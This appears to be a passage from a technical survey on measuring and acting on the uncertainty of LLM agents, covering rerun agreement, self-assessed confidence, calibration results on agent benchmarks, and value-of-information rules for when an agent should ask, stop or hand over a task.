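The scores also don't account for the customer. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable a simulated customer's messages were, and the estimates differed markedly from the simulator's probabilities. A separate model prompted to predict the customer often gave closer estimates.

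### Agreement among repeated runs

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Suppose a model answers "Which airport does the user need?" ten times, wording each answer differently. Six answers mean JFK, three mean Newark and one means LaGuardia. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.3 bits. Without the grouping, the ten different strings would have an entropy of 3.3 bits, most of it due to wording.

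An agent's final message is a poor basis for this comparison, because "Your flight is booked" reads the same whichever flight the agent booked. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore also compared what the agent did. If $S$ is the set of action types in the original run and $S_j$ the set in rerun $j$, their action-set agreement over $m$ reruns is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}.$$

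If the original run searched, asked a question and booked, a rerun that searched and booked without asking scores 2/3. A rerun that did all three but booked another date scores 1, because the measure ignores what the agent entered. Outcome agreement can detect this difference. A second language model reads the two transcripts, without seeing the grade, and decides whether they reached the same result. When its decisions were checked against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of runs, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

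Agreement between runs shows that a result is repeatable, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $q$, and all its failures end in the same way. A successful run then agrees with another run with probability $q$, and a failed run does so with probability $1-q$. If the agent solves the task one time in five, successful runs look like outliers because they agree with another run only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for failed runs. Agreement predicts success better when failures end in many different ways.

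The method works without token probabilities, but each rerun takes about as much computation as the original attempt. It also needs a simulation or a way to undo the agent's actions, because otherwise rerunning a task such as booking a flight could buy several tickets.

### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model states in words. To get the "probability of True", a developer asks the model whether the attempt succeeded and reads the probability it gives to the token "True". This method requires access to token probabilities, whereas verbalized confidence works with any model. Either method takes one extra model call if the developer asks once, at the end of the attempt.

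Results depend on what the model is asked to judge. Oh and colleagues asked the model after every turn whether its current action was correct, then averaged the answers. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the model the transcript up to its last action and asked whether the whole attempt had succeeded. An average over turns can be high for a failed attempt if the model is confident in every action but wrong about one that matters.

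### Results on customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 (2025) and Kimi-K2.5 (early 2026) on the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each part has 114 tasks, and each model tried each task once. The table gives the AUROC of three signals, each averaged over the whole attempt.

| Model and domain | Tasks solved | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Verbalized confidence |
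|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's results on telecom show a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5 failed just four telecom tasks, so its figures in the last row could easily have been very different.

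Bouchard and Chauhan ran a broader comparison in 2026 with gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They used three parts of τ²-bench (airline, retail and telecom) and 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, another test of tool use over several turns. For each task, they used the signals to classify one main run and did three reruns to measure agreement.

For each family of signals, the table gives the average and maximum of 20 AUROCs, one for each combination of model and dataset. Each AUROC is the family's best score for that combination.

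| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | One call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement of actions | Three runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three runs, six comparisons by a small model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement of outcomes | Three runs, three calls to a judge | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Picking the best score in each family after seeing the results favours families with many scores, which is the optimizer's curse again. Even the best of the twelve token-probability scores did poorly. Agreement of outcomes is the only score in its family, so its 0.69 is not inflated in this way. Beyond the reruns, it costs only about 0.2 cents per task for the judge.

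Self-assessment is the natural first choice because it did nearly as well as the best agreement scores with a fraction of the compute, but it was unreliable across domains. The probability the model assigned to "True" had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Calibration varied as much across the two kinds of self-assessment, with an ECE of 0.10 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom and up to 0.56 elsewhere.

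Depending on how the turns were combined, higher token probabilities could predict either success or failure. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging sequence probability across turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. The same rule could also work in one domain and fail in another. Taking the least confident turn gave gpt-4o-mini an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. Of the 240 token-based results, 91 were below 0.5, and 21 of those had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5. About six would be expected by chance if none of the scores had predictive value. SAUP-style weighting of the turns didn't help, although the records lacked some of the inputs the original method uses.

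Outcome agreement also did worse than chance in one case, with an AUROC of 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on the telecom tasks. The model solved only 11% of them, and Bouchard and Chauhan explain that the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures, much as in the example of a task solved one time in five.

Most differences between the leading signals are too small to trust. The margin of error on an AUROC is typically about ±0.10, and ±0.17 where there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On the 50 airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. A developer would have to test the signals on the intended model and task before relying on any of them.

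### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Customer-service tasks are short, and most of these models were small. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied longer programming tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. Its 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

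Each model attempted the tasks as an agent, and a separate copy of it estimated the chance of success. The copy was given the task and the existing code before the work, the attempt so far during the work, and the finished patch afterwards. It could read files but not run anything. In a last variant, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving the estimate.

| When the model estimated | GPT, mean estimate | Gemini, mean estimate | Claude, mean estimate | GPT, AUROC | Gemini, AUROC | Claude, AUROC |
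|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67% | 87% | 58% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% | | | |

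All three models greatly overestimated the chance that the finished patches would succeed. Every model ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work began than after seeing the finished patch, despite having less information, but each difference was well within chance variation. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the copy of the model that had seen only the code gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent could find the right setting for a browser component. The reviewing copy gave 82% after seeing a reasonable-looking patch, which failed.

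The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but about equally in successful and failed attempts. Only Claude's drop in confidence was linked to the outcome, and the link was weak, with a larger drop in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

Flaws in the benchmark could explain some of the apparent overconfidence. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, for example because their instructions were misleading. If 30 of these 100 tasks were broken and every failure on them should have counted as a success, the true success rates would be at most 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below their average estimates. Wrong grades would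 also lower the AUROC, so the models may rank their work somewhat better than the table suggests.

Bias toward their own work doesn't explain the agents' overconfidence either. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did solve more tasks overall.

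### Overconfidence and poor ranking

Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. A developer can use past results to lower all the model's estimates, but this leaves their order unchanged, so they get no better at distinguishing tasks the model will complete from tasks it will fail.

Kaddour and colleagues tested two ways of combining each model's estimates of its success from before and after the work. Taking the higher estimate raised the AUROC to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude but made both models more overconfident. Taking the lower one improved calibration compared with the finished-patch estimate but reduced the AUROC to 0.57 for GPT and 0.54 for Claude.

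The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods compared, cutting it from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from 23 to 52 cents. It lowered GPT's estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. It lowered Claude's by 8 and 16 points and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that those two models found real bugs. With so few successes, however, the difference between good and bad patches wasn't statistically significant for Claude or Gemini.

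For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates did far better than the prompt, with an ECE of 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't state which data they used to fit the scaling, and the result looks too good for a test on new tasks. Even a forecaster who knew that the true success rate was 35% and always predicted it would typically be off by about 4 percentage points on 100 new tasks, by chance. The usual way of fitting Platt scaling makes the average forecast equal the success rate in the fitting data, so fitting and testing on the same 100 tasks would explain an ECE of 0.01. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the calibration error on new tasks.

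Even with a low ECE, these estimates would hardly help a developer decide which patches to check. Suppose the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. With a success rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.58, about two thirds of perfectly calibrated forecasts would lie between 29% and 41%.

Always forecasting each model's actual success rate would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own best estimates, made after reading the code and the patch, scored worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

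### When several models agree

Different models can overestimate the chance of success on the same tasks, so asking several of them may not correct the error. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models estimated the chance of success before each attempt. If any estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those.

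That figure is lower than any model's own success rate, so an agreement probably counted as right only if all three forecasts were right, which is a stricter test than whether one patch works. But Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so nearly every agreement must have been a shared forecast of success. Gemini's agreement added almost no information, because it would have forecast success for practically any task.

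With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those agreements. Part of the improvement may come from the models predicting failure together, which is often right when most attempts fail. Depending on the model, always predicting failure would have been right for 65% to 78% of attempts.

Agreement among forecasts also differs from the agreement among runs that Bouchard and Chauhan measured. Their method compares what the agent did in separate attempts, so it can detect instability from differences in the agent's actions. When three models all predict that a patch will work, they may agree only because they share a tendency to predict success.

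### Search agents and the effect of tools

Stated confidence can be much more informative when the agent has looked for an answer and either found it or failed to. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, many of which required long web searches. The models were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and each answered every question eight times. Their stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across models and question sets.

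The agents were still badly overconfident. Their mean confidence at the last step was 65%, about 34 points above their success rate of 31%. The ECE was also 0.34. It can match that gap only if confidence was too high at practically every level, so a developer could correct most of the error by lowering the estimates. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.85 would spread two thirds of the corrected forecasts between about 5% and 64%, which is wide enough for a developer to choose which answers to check and which to use.

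Agreement among eight runs did not generally predict success better than the agent's stated confidence. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on two models. Stated confidence did better on both sets of web-search questions, while agreement, measured by a version of semantic entropy that counts answers, did better on a set of expert exam questions.

Halfway through the search, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of plan, such as dropping one clue and starting from another. On the English web-search questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change, and the average attempt had more than eight. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later abandons is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. Within five steps of the last change, the correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to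 between 0.3 and 0.5.

On command-line tasks, where earlier actions change files and are harder to abandon, stated confidence was already more useful early on. GLM-4.7 and the two Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, far above the results for coding in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the agents could run commands and see the output, while the reviewing copies could only read the code. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

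*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) supports the idea that feedback from running code matters. Search tools made agents more overconfident than they were without tools, whereas code interpreters made them less overconfident. The paper attributes this to web pages being noisy and sometimes seeming to confirm a wrong answer, while a crash is clear evidence of an error. The finding is about how high agents' confidence is, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that search agents are good at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct.

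A high AUROC can also mean only that the agent's confidence reflects how hard each task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this from detecting whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. The confidence of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent playing the household game ALFWorld had an AUROC of 0.88 across different tasks. Across attempts at the same task, its AUROC was 0.65, while counting steps gave 0.75. The agent's confidence could therefore help decide which tasks to give it, but was less useful for noticing a failure in progress.

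### Measurements on newer models

Later models can still be overconfident. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) reported agents' self-assessments on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the hidden tests and GPT-5.5 passed 61%, and both overestimated their scores by about 20 points. Their ratings had little relation to how well they had done on each task.

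Tested separately, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, while Claude Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low. Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests, so it had few failures it could have mistaken for successes. Its result may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than better judgement.

The same researchers asked agents to predict how long a task would take, and the results show that a model can seem calibrated by luck. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed around an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses look accurate, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and overestimated fourfold. Neither model's guesses varied much with the time it needed.

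Smaller models seem to overestimate their chances of success more. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of solving command-line tasks before they started. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 points too high, Tmax-9B's 22 and Qwen3.5-9B's 38. On the harder one, all three models gave lower estimates, but their success rates fell by more.

Calibration can also differ sharply between two strong models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more, and in that range its stated confidence was about 98% but its accuracy was about 82%. On the clean version of the questions, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range, with 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy, but only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right. It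 became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The available evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra covers their judgements about science, not forecasts of their own success. In *NIBench* (2026), both models analysed brain-imaging data and decided whether claims were supported, contradicted or undetermined. Each was right 73.1% of the time and made 29 errors. Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 of its errors and too cautious in 11, while Astra was too certain in seven and too cautious in 22. A correction that makes Opus 5.5 more cautious would therefore make Astra's judgements worse.

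### Training for calibration

Developers can reward calibration while training the model, instead of correcting its estimates afterwards. Damani et al. did this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). One such reward, worked out in the section on calibration, is a point for success minus the squared error of the stated probability.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applied outcome-based training to agents, using the Brier score of the confidence they stated during a task. Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. Because Qwen2.5-7B solved only 20% of the tasks before training, an agent could achieve much of that reduction by learning to state low confidence. Comparing attempts at the same task is therefore a harder test of whether the agent learned to notice failure.

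Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a small model to predict its success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. According to *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), the method turns the token probabilities at each step into 48 features, such as how confidence changes over time and how stable it is. A regularised logistic regression then converts the features into a probability of success. Unlike Platt scaling, which rescales a single score, this method can change which attempts rank highest.

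The method needs access to token probabilities and a set of attempts with known outcomes, though not always from the same task. A version trained only on several other datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on GAIA, a test for general assistants. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* also reports that transfer is limited when the new tasks differ too much from the training tasks. Updating the agent could cause the same problem, since its old attempts may no longer resemble its new ones.

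Developers without access to token probabilities can train a predictor on the agent's written reasoning. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin had a language model compare passages of reasoning by how abstract or detailed they were. A classifier then used the changes in this level over an attempt to predict a software agent's failures, with an AUROC of 0.89. Using the scores to select among five attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at science olympiad problems raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%; perfect selection would have reached about 83%. Selecting by these scores also did better than a baseline that used only reasoning length. But the signal did not work on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond or on reasoning by Qwen3-30B.

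## When to ask, check, stop or continue

An uncertainty estimate helps an agent only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose a right booking is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong one costs 100, and a question costs 1 in time and irritation. If the agent books at once and has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected result is

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100.$$

If the agent asks first and the answer resolves its uncertainty, it books correctly and earns 9. Booking at once has an expected payoff of $110p - 100$, where $p$ is the agent's confidence that the booking is right. This exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 109/110, or 99.1%. If the agent can't ask, it should book when $p$ is above 100/110, or 90.9%, because doing nothing earns 0. *MICE for CATs* (2025) derives thresholds for software calls in the same way, without the option to ask. When a wrong call loses as much as a right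 one gains, the threshold is 50%.

The 99.1% threshold assumes that the user's answer resolves the agent's doubt. If the doubt is about a transit visa rule that the user has never heard of, asking the user won't resolve it. The table shows the expected points in both situations, assuming the agent takes the best action after asking.

| Confidence | Would the answer settle it? | Book at once | Ask first | Stop | Best action |
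|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | −12 | 9 | 0 | Ask |
| 80% | No | −12 | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| 95% | Yes | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | No | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Book |

Two histories with the same risk of failure can therefore call for different actions, even if the agent knows that risk exactly. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction in its labelling rules, which warn against asking as a cautious default and prescribe "cannot answer" when no realistic clarification would help.

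### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the result from choosing after seeing the information instead of before. For a question with possible answers $z$, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, h, z]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, h],$$

where $U$ is the result in points, $a$ an action and $h$ the history. At 95% confidence, a question that settles everything is worth $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$ points. At 80% it is worth 10, because without it the agent would stop and earn nothing. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking.

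Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in a date, and the user would notice a wrong date with probability $s$ and otherwise confirm it. The question is then worth $5.5s$, which is enough to justify asking if the user catches more than 18% of errors.

Value of information differs from information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question with the largest information gain and asks it if that gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. But suppose an agent has no idea whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat, and is 95% sure of the date. Asking about the seat gains a full bit, while checking the date gains only 0.29 bits. If seats can be changed for free, the question about the date is worth far more. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents to ask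 questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This avoids the problem only to the extent that the description of the goal leaves out unimportant details.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply value of information to the parameters of a software call, such as the date, two airports and cabin class that a flight booking might need. Their agent tracks which tools and parameter values the user could mean, and picks the question with the highest expected value of perfect information. A penalty discourages it from asking about the same thing again. The method separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the language model will predict.

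In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. They object that fixed confidence thresholds need tuning for every task. No single threshold works in the booking example, where the right one is 99.1% or 90.9% depending on whether a useful question is available.

The idea is much older than language-model agents. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies it to a computer receptionist that chooses what to ask visitors. It notes that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations, which quickly becomes infeasible.

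### The gain from stepping in

Asking is one of several ways to interrupt an agent. A supervisor, human or automatic, might also hand the task to a stronger model or end it. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage of an action $i$ as

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(i), h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h].$$

A failure probability describes only what happens if the agent continues, so the first term remains unknown even when the probability is calibrated. In the table's first two rows, booking at once earns −12 both times, but the advantage of asking is 21 points in one and 11 in the other. Thresholding the risk works when the advantage rises steadily with risk, as in a 1970 result by Chow, where the only alternative to answering is to abstain for a fixed penalty.

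Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much the missing term matters. They ran small language models in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, then returned to chosen points in each attempt and tried three actions from each point: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. This let them compare every decision rule with the best of the three results.

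A failure score with a calibration error of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.74 still led to poor decisions. When it put the risk of failure above 70%, handing over was the best action 46% of the time and quitting 48% of the time. The rule that used this score lost an average of 0.51 points of utility relative to the best action. The average loss fell to 0.09 when the researchers trained the same type of model to predict the result of handing over instead of the chance of failure, keeping the same inputs and decision procedure.

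Rescaling the failure score can't produce this improvement, because it leaves the cases in the same order. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 and left the quality of the decisions unchanged.

Those comparisons used a perfect expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when called. With the controller trained on the results of interventions, 45% of tasks succeeded and 35% were handed over. With a controller triggered by failure risk, 37% succeeded and 48% were handed over. But on a scale where a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, the better controller scored 0.03 points higher than quitting every task at the first decision. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement over the risk-based controller came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. On two sets of reasoning questions, where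 the intervention was only a second look by the same model, the gain over the risk-based rule was small.

### When a warning does harm

An interruption can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. If a share $p$ of tasks fails without intervention, and stepping in rescues a share $r$ of those failures but spoils a share $d$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

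which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On questions from HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best, while GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70% under the best setting.

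Interventions helped slightly when the agent usually failed. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On 202 tasks, the best setting raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

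Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment. The net change it measures is informative, but the separate rates of rescued failures and spoiled successes can mislead. If an agent solves each task half the time at random, a second run would turn about half its failures into successes and half its successes into failures, even if nobody intervened.

### Reversibility and half-finished tasks

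If cancelling a wrong booking reduces the loss from 100 points to 10, the confidence an agent needs to book without asking falls from 99.1% to 95%.

Stopping also has worse consequences once the agent has committed itself. Suppose it has bought a non-refundable outbound ticket, and giving up now would lose 40 points. Continuing at 80% confidence still has an expected result of −12, which was worse than stopping at 0 before the purchase but is better than stopping at −40 now. If the agent can't ask, the minimum confidence at which it should continue has dropped from 90.9% to 54.5%. The risk of failure is still 20%, so someone who saw only that figure would miss the change.

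Lin and colleagues describe deciding when to hand over to a helper as an optimal stopping problem. Waiting may reveal whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible action in the meantime. A warning just before the agent pays for a non-refundable ticket is therefore more useful than a more accurate warning just after. Developers can also restrict the agent in advance, for example by withholding permission to buy such tickets. This limits the damage even when the agent's confidence is unreliable, but it also blocks some purchases that would have been right.

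### Three proposals for interaction

In their position paper, Kirchhof and colleagues criticise the two traditional kinds of uncertainty and propose three directions for research on agents that talk to people.

Their first is to study underspecified requests. A user may leave out the task itself or the details needed to carry it out. If $t$ stands for the possible tasks, the model's prediction averages over them:

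$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\, P(t \mid x)\, dt.$$

A model may spread its probability over several answers because it lacks the relevant facts or because the user's question is ambiguous. Training on more facts won't resolve the ambiguity, because only the user knows which meaning was intended. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. In another study they cite, the best model, GPT-3.5, detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Because GPT-3.5 is an older model, this result is weak evidence about current agents.

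The second proposal, interactive learning, is to reduce this doubt by asking the user questions. It resembles active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label, but it aims to solve the present request rather than improve the model in general. The agent must also judge what the user is likely to know and how many questions they will tolerate. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a model may ask a question only because people in its training data asked it in similar conversations, even if the user has already answered it. They accept that ordinary training on past conversations could largely solve standardised cases such as filling in a form.

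Their third proposal is that agents express their remaining doubt in more detail. An agent could name the competing possibilities, explain why it can't decide between them and say what information would settle the question. For example, it could say, "Your message could mean the 11th or the 18th. Your hotel confirmation would tell us which." Such a statement should cover the likely possibilities without listing every conceivable one. It should also reflect what the model has actually inferred. This is hard to check because a model can produce a plausible list of alternatives by drawing on similar texts.

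Plain numbers are still better when the recipient is another program because, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, a program can compare a number with a threshold more easily than it can interpret an explanation. An agent talking to a person also has reason to keep a number internally. In the booking example, "almost certainly the 11th" could describe either 97% or 99.5%, and the agent should ask at 97% and book at 99.5%. A number can also be scored against outcomes. An agent could use the number to decide whether to ask and the explanation to word the question.

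### Experiments with agents that act on their doubts

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state a confidence and a reason for doubt at every step, and kept both in memory. When confidence fell below a threshold, the agent reconsidered before acting. It generated three new proposals that addressed the stated doubt, then chose the action with the most support, weighted by confidence. If the support was still weak, it reread the full history.

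| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Several samples, most consistent answer | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop. The sampling row matters most for judging the method, because extra computation alone accounts for more than half the gain in both environments. The table doesn't hold the amount of computation equal. The method also did well in a separate comparison of success with the number of model calls, where a threshold of about 0.9 gave the best trade-off. Raising the threshold to 0.95 took many more calls for little benefit, because the agent began to check trivial steps.

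The paper reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures in ALFWorld and lost 3.6% of its successes, but these must be shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain. On that reading, the method corrected about 39% of failures and turned about 6% of successes into failures, so it would increase total successes wherever more than 13% of tasks fail. The result may differ from Vasudev and colleagues' 82% because the models were stronger or because the agent was told what to reconsider, not only that something was wrong. Reflection was also risky because it often raised confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones.

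In one test, Ma and colleagues had agents sample several actions and take the least uncertain one. The baseline picked one of the samples at random, so the comparison is less affected by differences in compute. With GPT-OSS-120B, taking the least uncertain action raised success on command-line tasks from 7.9% to 20.2%. The same uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.50 when it ranked that model's completed attempts, so a score can apparently help choose between actions even when it is no better than chance at predicting which attempts fail.

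Tests of clarification mostly measure whether an agent asks at the right moment. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed necessary details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld and checked whether agents flagged them as ambiguous. Asking models to report their confidence in the action separately from their uncertainty about the request worked better than existing methods. This test shows whether an agent can recognise that details are missing, but the agent also has to ask about the right detail and use the answer.

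*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten language models in 6,120 conversations with six types of simulated user and found that the models consistently asked too few questions. *Ask or Assume?* attributes similar behaviour in coding agents to training that rewards working alone. It proposes having one agent spot missing information and another write the code. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) lists further tests, including When2Call, in which a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a question, answering directly and saying it can't answer.

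### Outcomes that nobody observes

When an agent stops because it is unsure, no one observes whether it would have succeeded. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 booking requests, books the 800 for which its confidence is above 90.9%, and declines the other 200, for which its confidence is 60%. The developer can check the high estimates against 800 results but has no results for the low ones. If 95% of the declined bookings would have succeeded, the agent has given up an average of 4.5 points on each, or 900 in total, and the developer can't detect this loss from the agent's records. A recalibration curve fitted to the 800 results would have to extrapolate to 60%.

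An agent learns more by asking a question than by stopping. If the user corrects its guess with "No, next Friday", the agent learns that the guess was wrong and can check how confident it had been. If it stops and hands the task over, it learns only whether the helper succeeded.

One remedy is to continue at random in a small, known share of the cases where the agent would normally stop. Reweighting the results, as with the coin tosses collected adaptively, gives a fair estimate for all such cases. But measuring a success rate near 60% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 96 bookings. At 60% confidence, each booking has an expected loss of 34 points, so the check would lose about 3,300 points, as much as 360 settled bookings earn. Random continuation is more practical for searches, drafts and free holds on a seat, but success at these harmless steps may be a poor guide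 to how the declined purchases would have turned out.

The same gap affects decisions to look something up. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that a single run can't reveal the exact value of a tool call, because it shows the result either with the call or without it. For diagnosis, the researchers made the agent commit to an answer immediately before and after each call. This takes little extra computation and shows whether the call changed its answer, but it can miss calls that help by changing what the agent does several steps later.

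Replay in a simulator can supply the missing outcomes, as in the ALFWorld experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues. They kept a replay only if it matched the original run step by step, then tried every action from the same point. This took about twice as much computation as running only the continuation. In a version with four possible actions, trying only the quarter of the additional branches with the most uncertain predictions preserved 92% of the benefit. Chance also affects each branch, so they repeated some branches five times. The best action changed at 4% of the points in ALFWorld and 8% in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

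Replay requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which an airline's live booking system can't. The results are also specific to the helper used. When the expert was limited to two or three steps, the only model trained on intervention results that still beat the failure score was the one that predicted the value of both continuing and handing over. Similarly, if a simulated customer always knows the date and answers correctly, replay will overstate the value of asking a real traveller.
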